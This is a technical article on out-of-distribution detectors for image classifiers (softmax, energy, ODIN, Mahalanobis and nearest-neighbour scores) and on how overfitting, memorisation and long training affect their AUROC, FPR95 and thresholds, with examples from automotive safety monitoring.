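# Overfitting in deep networks and the reliability of out-of-distribution detectors

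## What an out-of-distribution detector reads from a network and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. Inputs that do come from it are in-distribution (ID). An ordinary image classifier has no "none of these" answer, so a network trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to every picture, including an X-ray or a square of static, and often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a small network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. An OOD detector computes a score from the network for each input and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to accept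 the input as ID or reject it as OOD.

An out-of-distribution detector computes its score from the network, so any change that training makes to the network can also affect the detector. Overfitting, which loosely means fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones, can alter the network's confidence, raw class scores and internal activations. Whether this harms the detector depends on which of these quantities it uses and how its performance is judged.

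### Supervisors and the SOTIF standard

Engineers who install a detector beside a deployed network call it a supervisor. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) defines a supervisor as a monitoring system that has access to the training data, the inputs and the network's activations, and returns a single anomaly score for each input. The paper's application is automated driving, where a camera network will eventually encounter a scene unlike anything in its training data. The supervisor gives the vehicle the option to reject the network's answer, and another component can then take over. In one experiment summarised in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023), additional networks took over whenever the supervisor rejected a pedestrian detector's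 output.

The existing car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. A network that classifies an overturned lorry as open sky has not malfunctioned in that sense, because every component worked as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448 or SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), first appeared as a provisional specification in January 2019 and covers hazards that arise because the intended function is not good enough. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Engineers search for unknown unsafe scenarios to make them known, then reduce the known unsafe ones by improving the function, restricting it or adding redundancy.

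Nobody can list every strange scene in advance, so some unknown unsafe scenarios will remain after this work. A supervisor is meant to handle those. In their proposal for applying the SOTIF standard, Henriksson and colleagues argue that following it should produce a safety requirement to include a supervisor. Henriksson adds that SOTIF does not explain how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

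### From pixels to a predicted class

Consider a photograph of a cat and a network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The network's layers turn the pixels $x$ into a vector $z$, typically of a few hundred numbers. These are the penultimate activations, or features. The final layer multiplies them by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class:

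$$f(x) = Wz + b$$

The ten resulting numbers are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change the confidence. With three classes, the logits (10, 4, 3) and (7, 1, 0) both give a confidence of 0.997, although every logit in the first set is 3 higher. If ID images tend to produce larger logits than OOD images, a detector that uses only confidence misses part of the evidence.

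### Scores that need only the network's output

The simplest detector uses confidence anyway. This is the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline after observing that correctly classified ID images tend to get higher confidence than misclassified or OOD ones. They warned that confidence is misleading when taken at face value, but the detector can still work when OOD inputs have high confidence, as long as ID inputs usually have higher confidence.

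The maximum logit skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends the maximum logit for problems with many classes. If a network produces equally high logits for two similar dog breeds, softmax splits the probability between them and confidence drops to about a half, even though the picture plainly shows a dog. The maximum logit stays high. There is no consensus that the maximum logit is better in general. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects that it ignores the other classes, and rates a softmax score with an adjustable temperature as generally better at separating ID from OOD inputs.

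Energy combines all the logits and keeps their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, here 1. Low energy indicates an ID input, so the detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score. A little algebra connects the three scores:

$$-E(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$$

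The last term lies between 0 and $\log K$, which is about 2.3 for ten classes. When confidence is close to 1, the term is near 0, so energy and the maximum logit are nearly the same detector. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave similar confidences to a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

They blame the weakness of confidence partly on a softmax output that has overfitted to the labels. According to their analysis, energy works because the usual training loss lowers it on the training data. The loss acts directly only on the training images, however, and lowers the energy of new ID images only to the extent that the network handles them similarly. Another weakness of energy is that some classes receive larger logits than others whatever the image. *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct this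 by subtracting each class's average logit, estimated on ID data, before computing the energy.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score and altered what goes into it. Their method, ODIN, divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. It also computes how each pixel affects the largest softmax probability $S(x;T)$, and shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

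$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

The altered image goes through the network again, and $S(\tilde{x};T)$ is the score. The pixel shift can raise the score more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores. Raising the temperature also helps. At $T = 1000$, a value used in the paper, the exponentials in the softmax are almost linear, so the score ranks images by how far the largest logit is above the average logit. At $T = 1$, such differences barely change the score once it is close to 1. $T$ and $\varepsilon$ were tuned on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, which a deployed system would not have, although the paper reports that the choice of tuning data appears not to matter much.

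### Scores fitted to training activations

OpenMax, from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), compares each input with a record of how the network responded to its training images. The paper calls the vector it uses the penultimate layer, but this is the vector of class scores just before the softmax, in other words the logits. Fitting runs class by class:

1. Collect the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly, and average them into a class mean $\mu_k$.
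2. Measure how far each of those vectors lies from $\mu_k$.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted tail describes how far from the mean a genuine member of the class can plausibly lie.

For a new image, OpenMax gives each of the top few classes a weight $\omega_k$ between 0 and 1, which is smaller the further the image lies in that class's tail. The other classes keep a weight of 1. Each logit becomes $\omega_k f_k(x)$, and the total amount removed, $\sum_k (1-\omega_k) f_k(x)$, becomes the logit of an extra "unknown" class. The detector then applies a softmax to all the logits, including the new one, and rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below the threshold.

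The Mahalanobis score works on the features $z$. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of training features and measures the distance from the new image to the nearest cloud:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_k \; -(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

In this formula $\mu_k$ is the mean feature vector of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that describes how widely the features spread in each direction. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training features vary little. All the classes share one $\Sigma$ because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own. The original version, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), also perturbs the input, much as ODIN does, and combines scores from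 several layers.

Nearest-neighbour detection drops the Gaussian assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every feature vector to length 1, stores those of the training images, and scores a new image by its distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\left\| \frac{z}{\|z\|} - z_{(k)} \right\|$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is that stored neighbour. The reference data can supply the threshold as well. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for every image in its reference set and sets the cutoff at a high quantile of the results.

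| Score | What it uses for a new image | What it needs beforehand, apart from a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Softmax probabilities | Nothing |
| Maximum logit | Logits | Nothing |
| Energy | Logits | A temperature, usually 1 |
| ODIN | Logits and the gradient at the input | A temperature and a perturbation size |
| OpenMax | Logits | Class means and Weibull tails from training images |
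| Mahalanobis | Penultimate activations | Class means and a covariance matrix from training images |
| Nearest neighbour | Penultimate activations | Stored activations of training images |

The right-hand column matters most for overfitting. The first four scores use no stored record of the training images, so overfitting can affect them only by changing the network's outputs for new ID and OOD inputs. This harms detection when it brings the two sets of scores closer together. OpenMax, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detection can be harmed in the same way, but they also compare new inputs with training activations. If an overfitted network produces tighter activations on its training images than on new images of the same classes, that standard is too narrow, and a new image of an ordinary cat can look like an outlier.

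There are many more detectors than these. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 and grouped them by the information they use: outputs, penultimate features, both together, features from several depths, or gradients. This grouping does not quite match the division between detectors that are fitted to training data and those that are not. For example, OpenMax uses only the logits of a new image but still depends on the training set.

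### The threshold and AUROC

Every detector described so far accepts an input if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. Since engineers cannot know beforehand which OOD inputs will appear, they normally choose $\lambda$ from ID data alone, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

Researchers usually compare detectors across all values of the threshold $\lambda$. They plot the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as $\lambda$ varies, and report the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

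Suppose four ID images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD images score 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. These form 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD image.

- The ID image at 0.99 outscores all 4 OOD images.
- The image at 0.95 outscores 3, losing only to 0.97.
- The image at 0.90 also outscores 3.
- The image at 0.60 outscores 2.

The total is 12 of 16, for an AUROC of 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can become more confident without its AUROC changing. Suppose further training makes the network more confident about everything and shrinks each score's distance from 1 by a factor of ten. The ID scores become 0.999, 0.995, 0.99 and 0.96, and the OOD scores become 0.997, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.94. Their order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But suppose an engineer had fixed the threshold in the vehicle at 0.65 before the change. The detector used to reject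 two of the four OOD images, and now it accepts every image.

Choosing a new threshold from the changed network's ID scores would fix this failure, but no threshold can fix the detector if its scores no longer rank ID and OOD images correctly. So evidence that overfitting raises confidence on OOD images does not by itself show that overfitting ruins a detector. That also depends on what happened to the ID scores and whether anyone reset the threshold.

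### FPR95 and which class is positive

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, which is one point on the ROC curve. The original example has only four ID images, so reaching 95% means accepting all four. That requires lowering the threshold to 0.60, which also admits the OOD images scored 0.97 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 50%. Because the threshold is usually calculated from the same ID test scores being evaluated, FPR95, like AUROC, can't reveal that a deployed threshold is out of date.

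The two measures can still disagree, because FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. When Liu and colleagues replaced confidence with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house-number images alone, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC got slightly worse.

The automotive paper *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) treats outliers as the positive class, as does their earlier study. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the supervisor rejects 95% of OOD inputs. In the four-image example, the supervisor must reject every OOD image, including the one at 0.97, and it also rejects three of the four ID images. FPR95 is therefore 75%, compared with 50% under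 the usual convention. FPR95 values are not comparable across the two conventions, but AUROC values are, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in deployment. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs produces about fifty false alarms for every OOD input.

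### Coverage

A safety engineer also cares whether the network's answers on accepted inputs are correct. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error on those inputs. A stricter threshold for accepting inputs usually lowers both.

Henriksson gives the example of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and must reach 95% overlap between predicted and true regions, which allows a risk of 0.05. The network misses this target if it accepts every pixel. Rejecting doubtful pixels until risk falls to 0.05 reduces coverage, the fraction of pixels accepted, to 0.62. No threshold would meet a 98% requirement. Henriksson drew the curve of risk against coverage from training images, so an overfitted network could need a much stricter threshold on new streets than it suggests.

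Henriksson and colleagues report two versions of coverage on an equal mixture of ID and OOD images, where a supervisor that removed all the outliers and only the outliers would score 50%. One version tightens the threshold until accuracy on the accepted images matches the classifier's accuracy on ID test images alone. This penalises good classifiers, because they have a higher accuracy to match. The other allows every network the same 10% error, which makes the comparison fairer.

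### Near and far OOD

All of these figures also depend on which OOD images are in the test. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, calls a dataset near-OOD if its images differ from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD if they also clearly differ in general appearance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain similar photographs of other objects. The far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), observes that most earlier research had tested on far-OOD data and so gave too little weight to near-OOD detection, which is harder.

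Near-OOD and far-OOD are defined differently for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ImageNet's classes are too varied for a clean division by meaning, so the benchmark divides the datasets by how hard they are to detect. Far-OOD datasets are therefore easier to detect on ImageNet partly by definition.

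An image that looks nothing like the training data can still be hard to detect. Liang and colleagues tested confidence as a detector on a network trained on CIFAR-100. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the detector also accepted 66.6% of cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs and 99.2% of Gaussian noise images. Yet AUROC was slightly higher for the noise, at 84.3% against 82.0%. These results can both be true if the noise images had middling confidence, above the 5% of ID images with the lowest confidence but below most of the others. ODIN, applied to the same network, cut the share of noise images accepted to 1.0%.

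## What overfitting means, and how it differs from memorisation and overtraining

In the textbook sense, a network overfits when it does well on its training data and poorly on new data from the same distribution. Researchers also use the word for test loss that rises late in training, memorisation of individual examples, training that continues after the training error has reached zero, and very large networks. These conditions often occur together, but not always, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect a detector in the same way.

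"Overtraining" is even vaguer. It means training a network for longer than is good for it, but the cutoff depends on what one measures. The lowest test loss, the lowest test error and the first zero training error can occur at three different epochs (passes through the training data).

### The generalisation gap

A network $h$ has a true risk $L(h)$, the probability that it misclassifies a new example, and an empirical risk $L_n(h)$, the share of its $n$ training examples that it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference:

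$$\text{gap} = L(h) - L_n(h)$$

In practice, the generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The meaning of "generalization error" varies between papers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use it for this gap, while Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, use it for the true risk.

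Lafon and Thomas set out the classical explanation of the gap, which concerns the class of functions that a model can represent. If the class is too small, none of its members captures the pattern in the data, and the model underfits. A larger class contains more functions that match the training data by luck, and training may pick one of those. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality, a standard result for two-class problems, limits the largest gap one should expect anywhere in the class:

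$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_h |L_n(h) - L(h)| \le 4\sqrt{\frac{V \log(n+1)}{n}}$$

Here $V$ is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The bound is useful when $n$ is far larger than $V$.

A classifier with a large gap between training and test accuracy can still be better than one with a small gap. A network with 70% training accuracy and 68% test accuracy has a gap of 2 points. One with 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy has a gap of 14 points, but it is much more accurate on the test set.

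### Networks that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues tested the classical explanation by giving every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label, without changing the images, the network or the training settings. The labels then had no relation to the images, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them.

A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance for ten classes. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy but scored 85.75% on the test data. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels, although the architecture and training error were the same. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.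 The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because noise images lie further apart from one another. On ImageNet, with more than a million random labels in 1,000 categories, training accuracy reached 95.20% without retuning.

The classical bound is uninformative here. A network that can fit every two-way labelling of 50,000 images has $V \geq 50{,}000$, which makes the right-hand side at least 13, even though the gap can never exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only $2n+d$ parameters to fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input values. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072, far fewer than ordinary networks have. Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise, did not account for the good test accuracy on true labels either. Random cropping and weight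 decay, which penalises large weights, together raised it from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised reasonably well without either.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this experiment shows only that explanations based on architecture alone are too weak, which leaves room for explanations that use the data or the training algorithm. Networks also learn something from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on a new task, and found that the earlier training could help or hurt.

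The capacity to fit any labels is a property of an architecture and its training procedure and does not depend on the current weights. Researchers can test for it by shuffling the labels, retraining and checking whether training accuracy approaches 100%. A large untrained network already has this capacity, although it has memorised nothing and has no generalisation gap.

### What networks learn first

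In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) argued that even networks able to memorise everything do not memorise real data, or at least not from the start of training. They trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. On random noise inputs, the error rate varied between examples no more than it would by chance. Real data therefore contains easy examples, which they attribute to simple patterns that the network learns within the first epoch.

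They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the false labels. This is a clear case of overtraining, because stopping at the peak would have given a better classifier. Detecting it requires tracking held-out accuracy throughout training, since the gap between training and held-out accuracy can widen even while held-out accuracy improves.

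Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little or no loss of accuracy on real data. They could not explain why networks learn simple patterns first. A partial answer exists for deep linear networks, which are much easier to analyse. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), these networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late.

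### Double descent

Enough further training can partly reverse the damage. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels for 4,000 epochs. In the wider networks, test error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Networks too narrow to fit the training set did not show the second fall. Model-wise double descent is the same pattern plotted against network size instead of training time.

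The peak tends to occur where the network can only just fit its training data. Lafon and Thomas describe this point with the effective model complexity of a training procedure, the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches roughly zero training error:

$$\text{EMC} = \max\{\, n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \epsilon \,\}$$

More capacity should reduce test error when EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, but it can help or harm when the two are nearly equal. Lafon and Thomas call this hypothesis informal, and it does not precisely define how wide the region near equality is. Longer training also raises EMC, which is why the curve appears over epochs as well as over model sizes. One explanation for the second fall in test error is that a network well past the threshold can fit the training set in many ways, and training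 tends to find a smooth one.

Later work has made double descent look less mysterious and less universal. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back some three decades before its revival in 2019 and reproduces it in a linear model. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the evidence from decision trees, boosting and linear regression. The tree experiment first added parameters by adding leaves to a single tree and then, once that tree could grow no further, by averaging more trees. Neither change produced a second descent on its own, and the double descent appeared only because the plot joined the two curves. Switching to averaging earlier moved the peak. Their analysis did not cover deep networks, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) found a related effect in networks on CIFAR-10. Past the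 point of perfect training accuracy, adding parameters reduced the effective number of parameters that the network used on test images.

The effect may also matter less in practice than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that early stopping should remove it, and that the effect generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers.

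The main difficulty for anyone studying detectors is experimental design, because observing double descent requires a series of network sizes or checkpoints. A comparison of one small network with one large one could find that size helps or harms, depending on which side of the peak each falls. Detection quality may or may not follow the same curve.

### Memorisation of single examples

Random labels show that a network can memorise, but not which examples it memorises on an ordinary dataset. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) supplied a definition that applies to one example at a time. Train a network on the full dataset, train another without example $i$, and compare how likely each is to give that example its label:

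$$\text{mem}(i) = p_{\text{with}}(i) - p_{\text{without}}(i)$$

The first term is the probability that a network trained on the full dataset predicts the example's label, and the second is the same probability for a network trained without that example. They are probabilities because training involves randomness, such as in the starting weights. Suppose a training photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Networks trained with it predict "dog" 98% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 3% of the time, so its score is 0.95. An ordinary, correctly labelled cat might have probabilities of 100% and 99%, for a score of 0.01, so a correct prediction on a training example doesn't show that the network memorised it.

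The average memorisation score over the training set is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on left-out examples. Since the latter estimates test accuracy, the average score is roughly the generalisation gap, and a network cannot have a large gap without memorising. But the gap does not show how the memorisation is spread across examples. A gap of 10 points could mean that the network has fully memorised a tenth of its examples, or that every example scores 0.1.

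Computing the memorisation score directly for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, approximated it by training 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they then compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They found that 18,099 images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Networks with different architectures memorised largely the same images.

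This is related to the earlier work on learning order, although Arpit and colleagues wrote about easy examples rather than typical ones. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) presents the two ideas together: networks learn simple examples quickly, and must memorise examples whose features occur only once in the training set.

Feldman had argued that such memorisation is necessary for the best accuracy. If many kinds of image are rare, the training set may contain only one example of each, and a network has to memorise that example to recognise the next one. It cannot distinguish a lone example of a rare kind from a labelling mistake, so it memorises both. Feldman and Zhang looked for evidence by measuring how much each memorised training image improved accuracy on each test image of the same class. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 strongly linked pairs involving 888 test images,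 774 of which were strongly linked to only one training image.

Removing the training images in these pairs reduced test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the linked test images. This is good evidence that some memorisation helps, but Feldman and Zhang report that the strongest links almost always joined near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. More than 80% of the links were weaker, and most of these joined images that looked alike but did not come from the same set.

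Two later surveys qualify the theory. *SoK* (2023), which covers memorisation research, stresses that many memorised examples help no test example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets, and warns that memorising many wrong labels may reduce accuracy.

Memorisation can also occur when there is hardly any gap between training and test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang found 35 strongly linked pairs of training and test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits where networks typically classify more than 99% of test images correctly.

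Where in the network memorisation happens matters for detectors that read activations. Feldman and Zhang took the penultimate activations of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 before. The activations already placed memorised images near others with the same label, so the final layer had almost nothing left to memorise. However, *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites other studies that locate memorisation in the last layers or scattered throughout the network, and finds no consensus.

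### Test loss that rises while accuracy improves

Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right. Networks train on log loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it can get worse while accuracy improves.

Early in training, a network might classify 71 of 100 test images correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.8 on each of those and 0.1 on each of the other 29. Its average loss would be 0.83. Later it might classify 73 correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99 on each of those but only 0.001 on each of the other 27. The error would have fallen from 29% to 27%, but the average loss would have risen to 1.87.

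Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this pattern in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Both error and loss fell at epoch 250, when the learning rate dropped. Test loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that large networks do overfit, but that the overfitting can appear in the probabilities rather than the classifications.

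Training keeps pushing up the probability of the correct class even after the network classifies an example correctly, because a higher probability always lowers the loss. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) notes that the loss reaches its minimum only when the network gives the correct class probability 1 on every training example, which would require infinitely large weights.

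One can detect the condition by recording test loss and test error at every checkpoint and checking whether the loss reaches its minimum before the error does. The gap between training and test accuracy can fail to reveal it. If training accuracy is already close to 100%, a fall in test error from 29% to 27% shrinks that gap by 2 points even while test loss rises.

### The terminal phase of training

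The terminal phase begins when training error first reaches zero and lasts until training stops. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, placed its start at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because mislabelled images sometimes prevent a perfect fit. Training accuracy alone is enough to detect this phase. During it, they observed neural collapse, the contraction of each class's activations towards a single point.

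Papyan and colleagues trained three architectures on seven datasets and compared test accuracy at the start of the terminal phase with test accuracy at the end of training. It rose in 18 of the 21 cases, with a median change of 0.35 points across all 21. For one network on STL-10, a small set of photographs, it rose from 67.79% to 70.81%. The three falls were on harder datasets, one on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet, and the largest was from 65.04% to 62.38% on ImageNet. The comparison favours runs that finish well, because the researchers tried up to 25 learning rates for each network and kept the one with the best test error in the last epoch. The results still show that training beyond zero training error need not reduce test accuracy. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings where more collapse comes with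 lower accuracy.

The test accuracy of one of the MNIST networks rose from 99.32% to 99.71% during the terminal phase. Although the network had trained well past zero training error, its generalisation gap was well under one percentage point.

An extreme case is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained a small transformer on division modulo 96, using 40% of the problems for training. Its training error fell almost to zero after about 5,000 steps, but its test accuracy reached its maximum only near 100,000. Anyone who had stopped training at 5,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorised the answers. The delay may be much less pronounced for photographs with noisy labels, which are very different from clean arithmetic.

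### Overfitted detectors

All the conditions so far concern the classifier. A detector also has its own settings, and these can overfit even if the network's weights never change.

One way to overfit a detector is to tune its settings on particular outliers. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on particular outliers, and the choice seemed to matter little in their case, but settings that suit house numbers may not suit X-rays. Researchers can check for this overfitting by tuning on one collection of outliers and measuring AUROC on another. A large drop suggests that the detector has learned to recognise the first collection, but the second may simply be harder, so the comparison also needs a detector tuned directly on the second.

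A detector can also overfit to one kind of network. For example, softmax with a temperature depends only on the logits divided by $T$. If a different training method doubles every logit, a temperature of 2 on the new network gives the same scores as a temperature of 1 on the old one. A temperature chosen for one network may therefore be wrong for another, even when the images and accuracy are the same. One way to check for this is to test the detector with the same settings on networks with other architectures and training methods.

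A stale threshold is a different fault. If an engineer sets the threshold using training images, and the network is more confident on those than on new in-distribution images, the detector will reject too many of the new ones. The cause is the network's generalisation gap, and the detector's other settings may be sound.

| Condition | Signal it could disturb | Question for the detector |
|---|---|---|
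| Generalisation gap | Activations, threshold | Do scores on training images describe new ID images? |
| Rising test loss | Confidence, threshold | Does confidence rise more on OOD inputs than on ID inputs? |
| Memorised examples | Activations, confidence | Does the detector accept OOD inputs that resemble a memorised example? |
| Terminal phase | Activations, confidence | Does further training move OOD inputs away from the ID classes or into them? |
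| Capacity and double descent | Confidence, activations | Does detection get worse and recover along with test error? |
| Overfitted detector | Threshold and other settings | Do the settings work on new outliers and other networks? |

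## Classification accuracy as a guide to detector quality

Many researchers have assumed that a classifier's test accuracy is a roughly reliable guide to how well it supports OOD detection, and the evidence partly supports them. The strength of that evidence depends on whether one compares checkpoints from one training run, networks with different architectures, or networks that share an architecture but not a training recipe. If accuracy were a reliable guide in general, engineers who already know it would hardly need to test the detector separately, and overfitting would matter only when it made the classifier worse.

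### Accuracy and detection during a training run

In their first study, Henriksson and colleagues trained two networks, VGG16 and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs and tested supervisors on them after every tenth epoch. VGG16 has 16 layers in series, while DenseNet is more modern and has extra connections between its layers. They trained each network three times. The first run included nothing extra to help the network generalise, and the second randomly altered the training images with noise, rotations, shifts and crops. The third kept these alterations and also changed the learning rate after 100 and 200 epochs. One supervisor used the maximum softmax probability and the other used OpenMax. The outliers were photographs from Tiny ImageNet.

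Over all the saved epochs, AUROC rose almost linearly with test accuracy. The most accurate epoch of each run gave these results:

| Network and run | Accuracy | Loss (×1000) | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, no support | 86.11% | 6.22 | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| VGG16, altered images | 91.20% | 3.34 | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| VGG16, altered images and variable learning rate | 91.95% | 3.67 | 81.4% | 84.0% |
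| DenseNet, no support | 89.84% | 4.09 | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| DenseNet, altered images | 93.11% | 2.54 | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| DenseNet, altered images and variable learning rate | 94.56% | 2.31 | 87.5% | 86.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC usually rise together, but the last VGG16 run is an exception. The variable learning rate raised accuracy by 0.75 points, but AUROC fell by 3.0 points for confidence and 1.3 for OpenMax. The loss, which appears to be the test loss, also rose. Ranking the six rows from lowest to highest loss gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest OpenMax AUROC, while ranking them by accuracy reverses one pair. Six rows are too few to establish that loss is the better guide, but we would expect this pattern if detectors are harmed by overfitting that affects a network's probabilities but not its classifications.

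Henriksson and colleagues also measured how many outliers each supervisor missed, and their plots over all epochs show more misses at the most accurate epochs. They concluded that better generalisation improves a supervisor at first, but that overfitting later makes it worse. The best epochs show no such consistent pattern. Between the second and third runs, DenseNet's miss rate rose from 70.4% to 73.9% for confidence but fell from 60.8% to 54.8% for OpenMax. VGG16's miss rate fell from 70.3% to 54.9% for confidence but rose from 61.4% to 79.9% for OpenMax.

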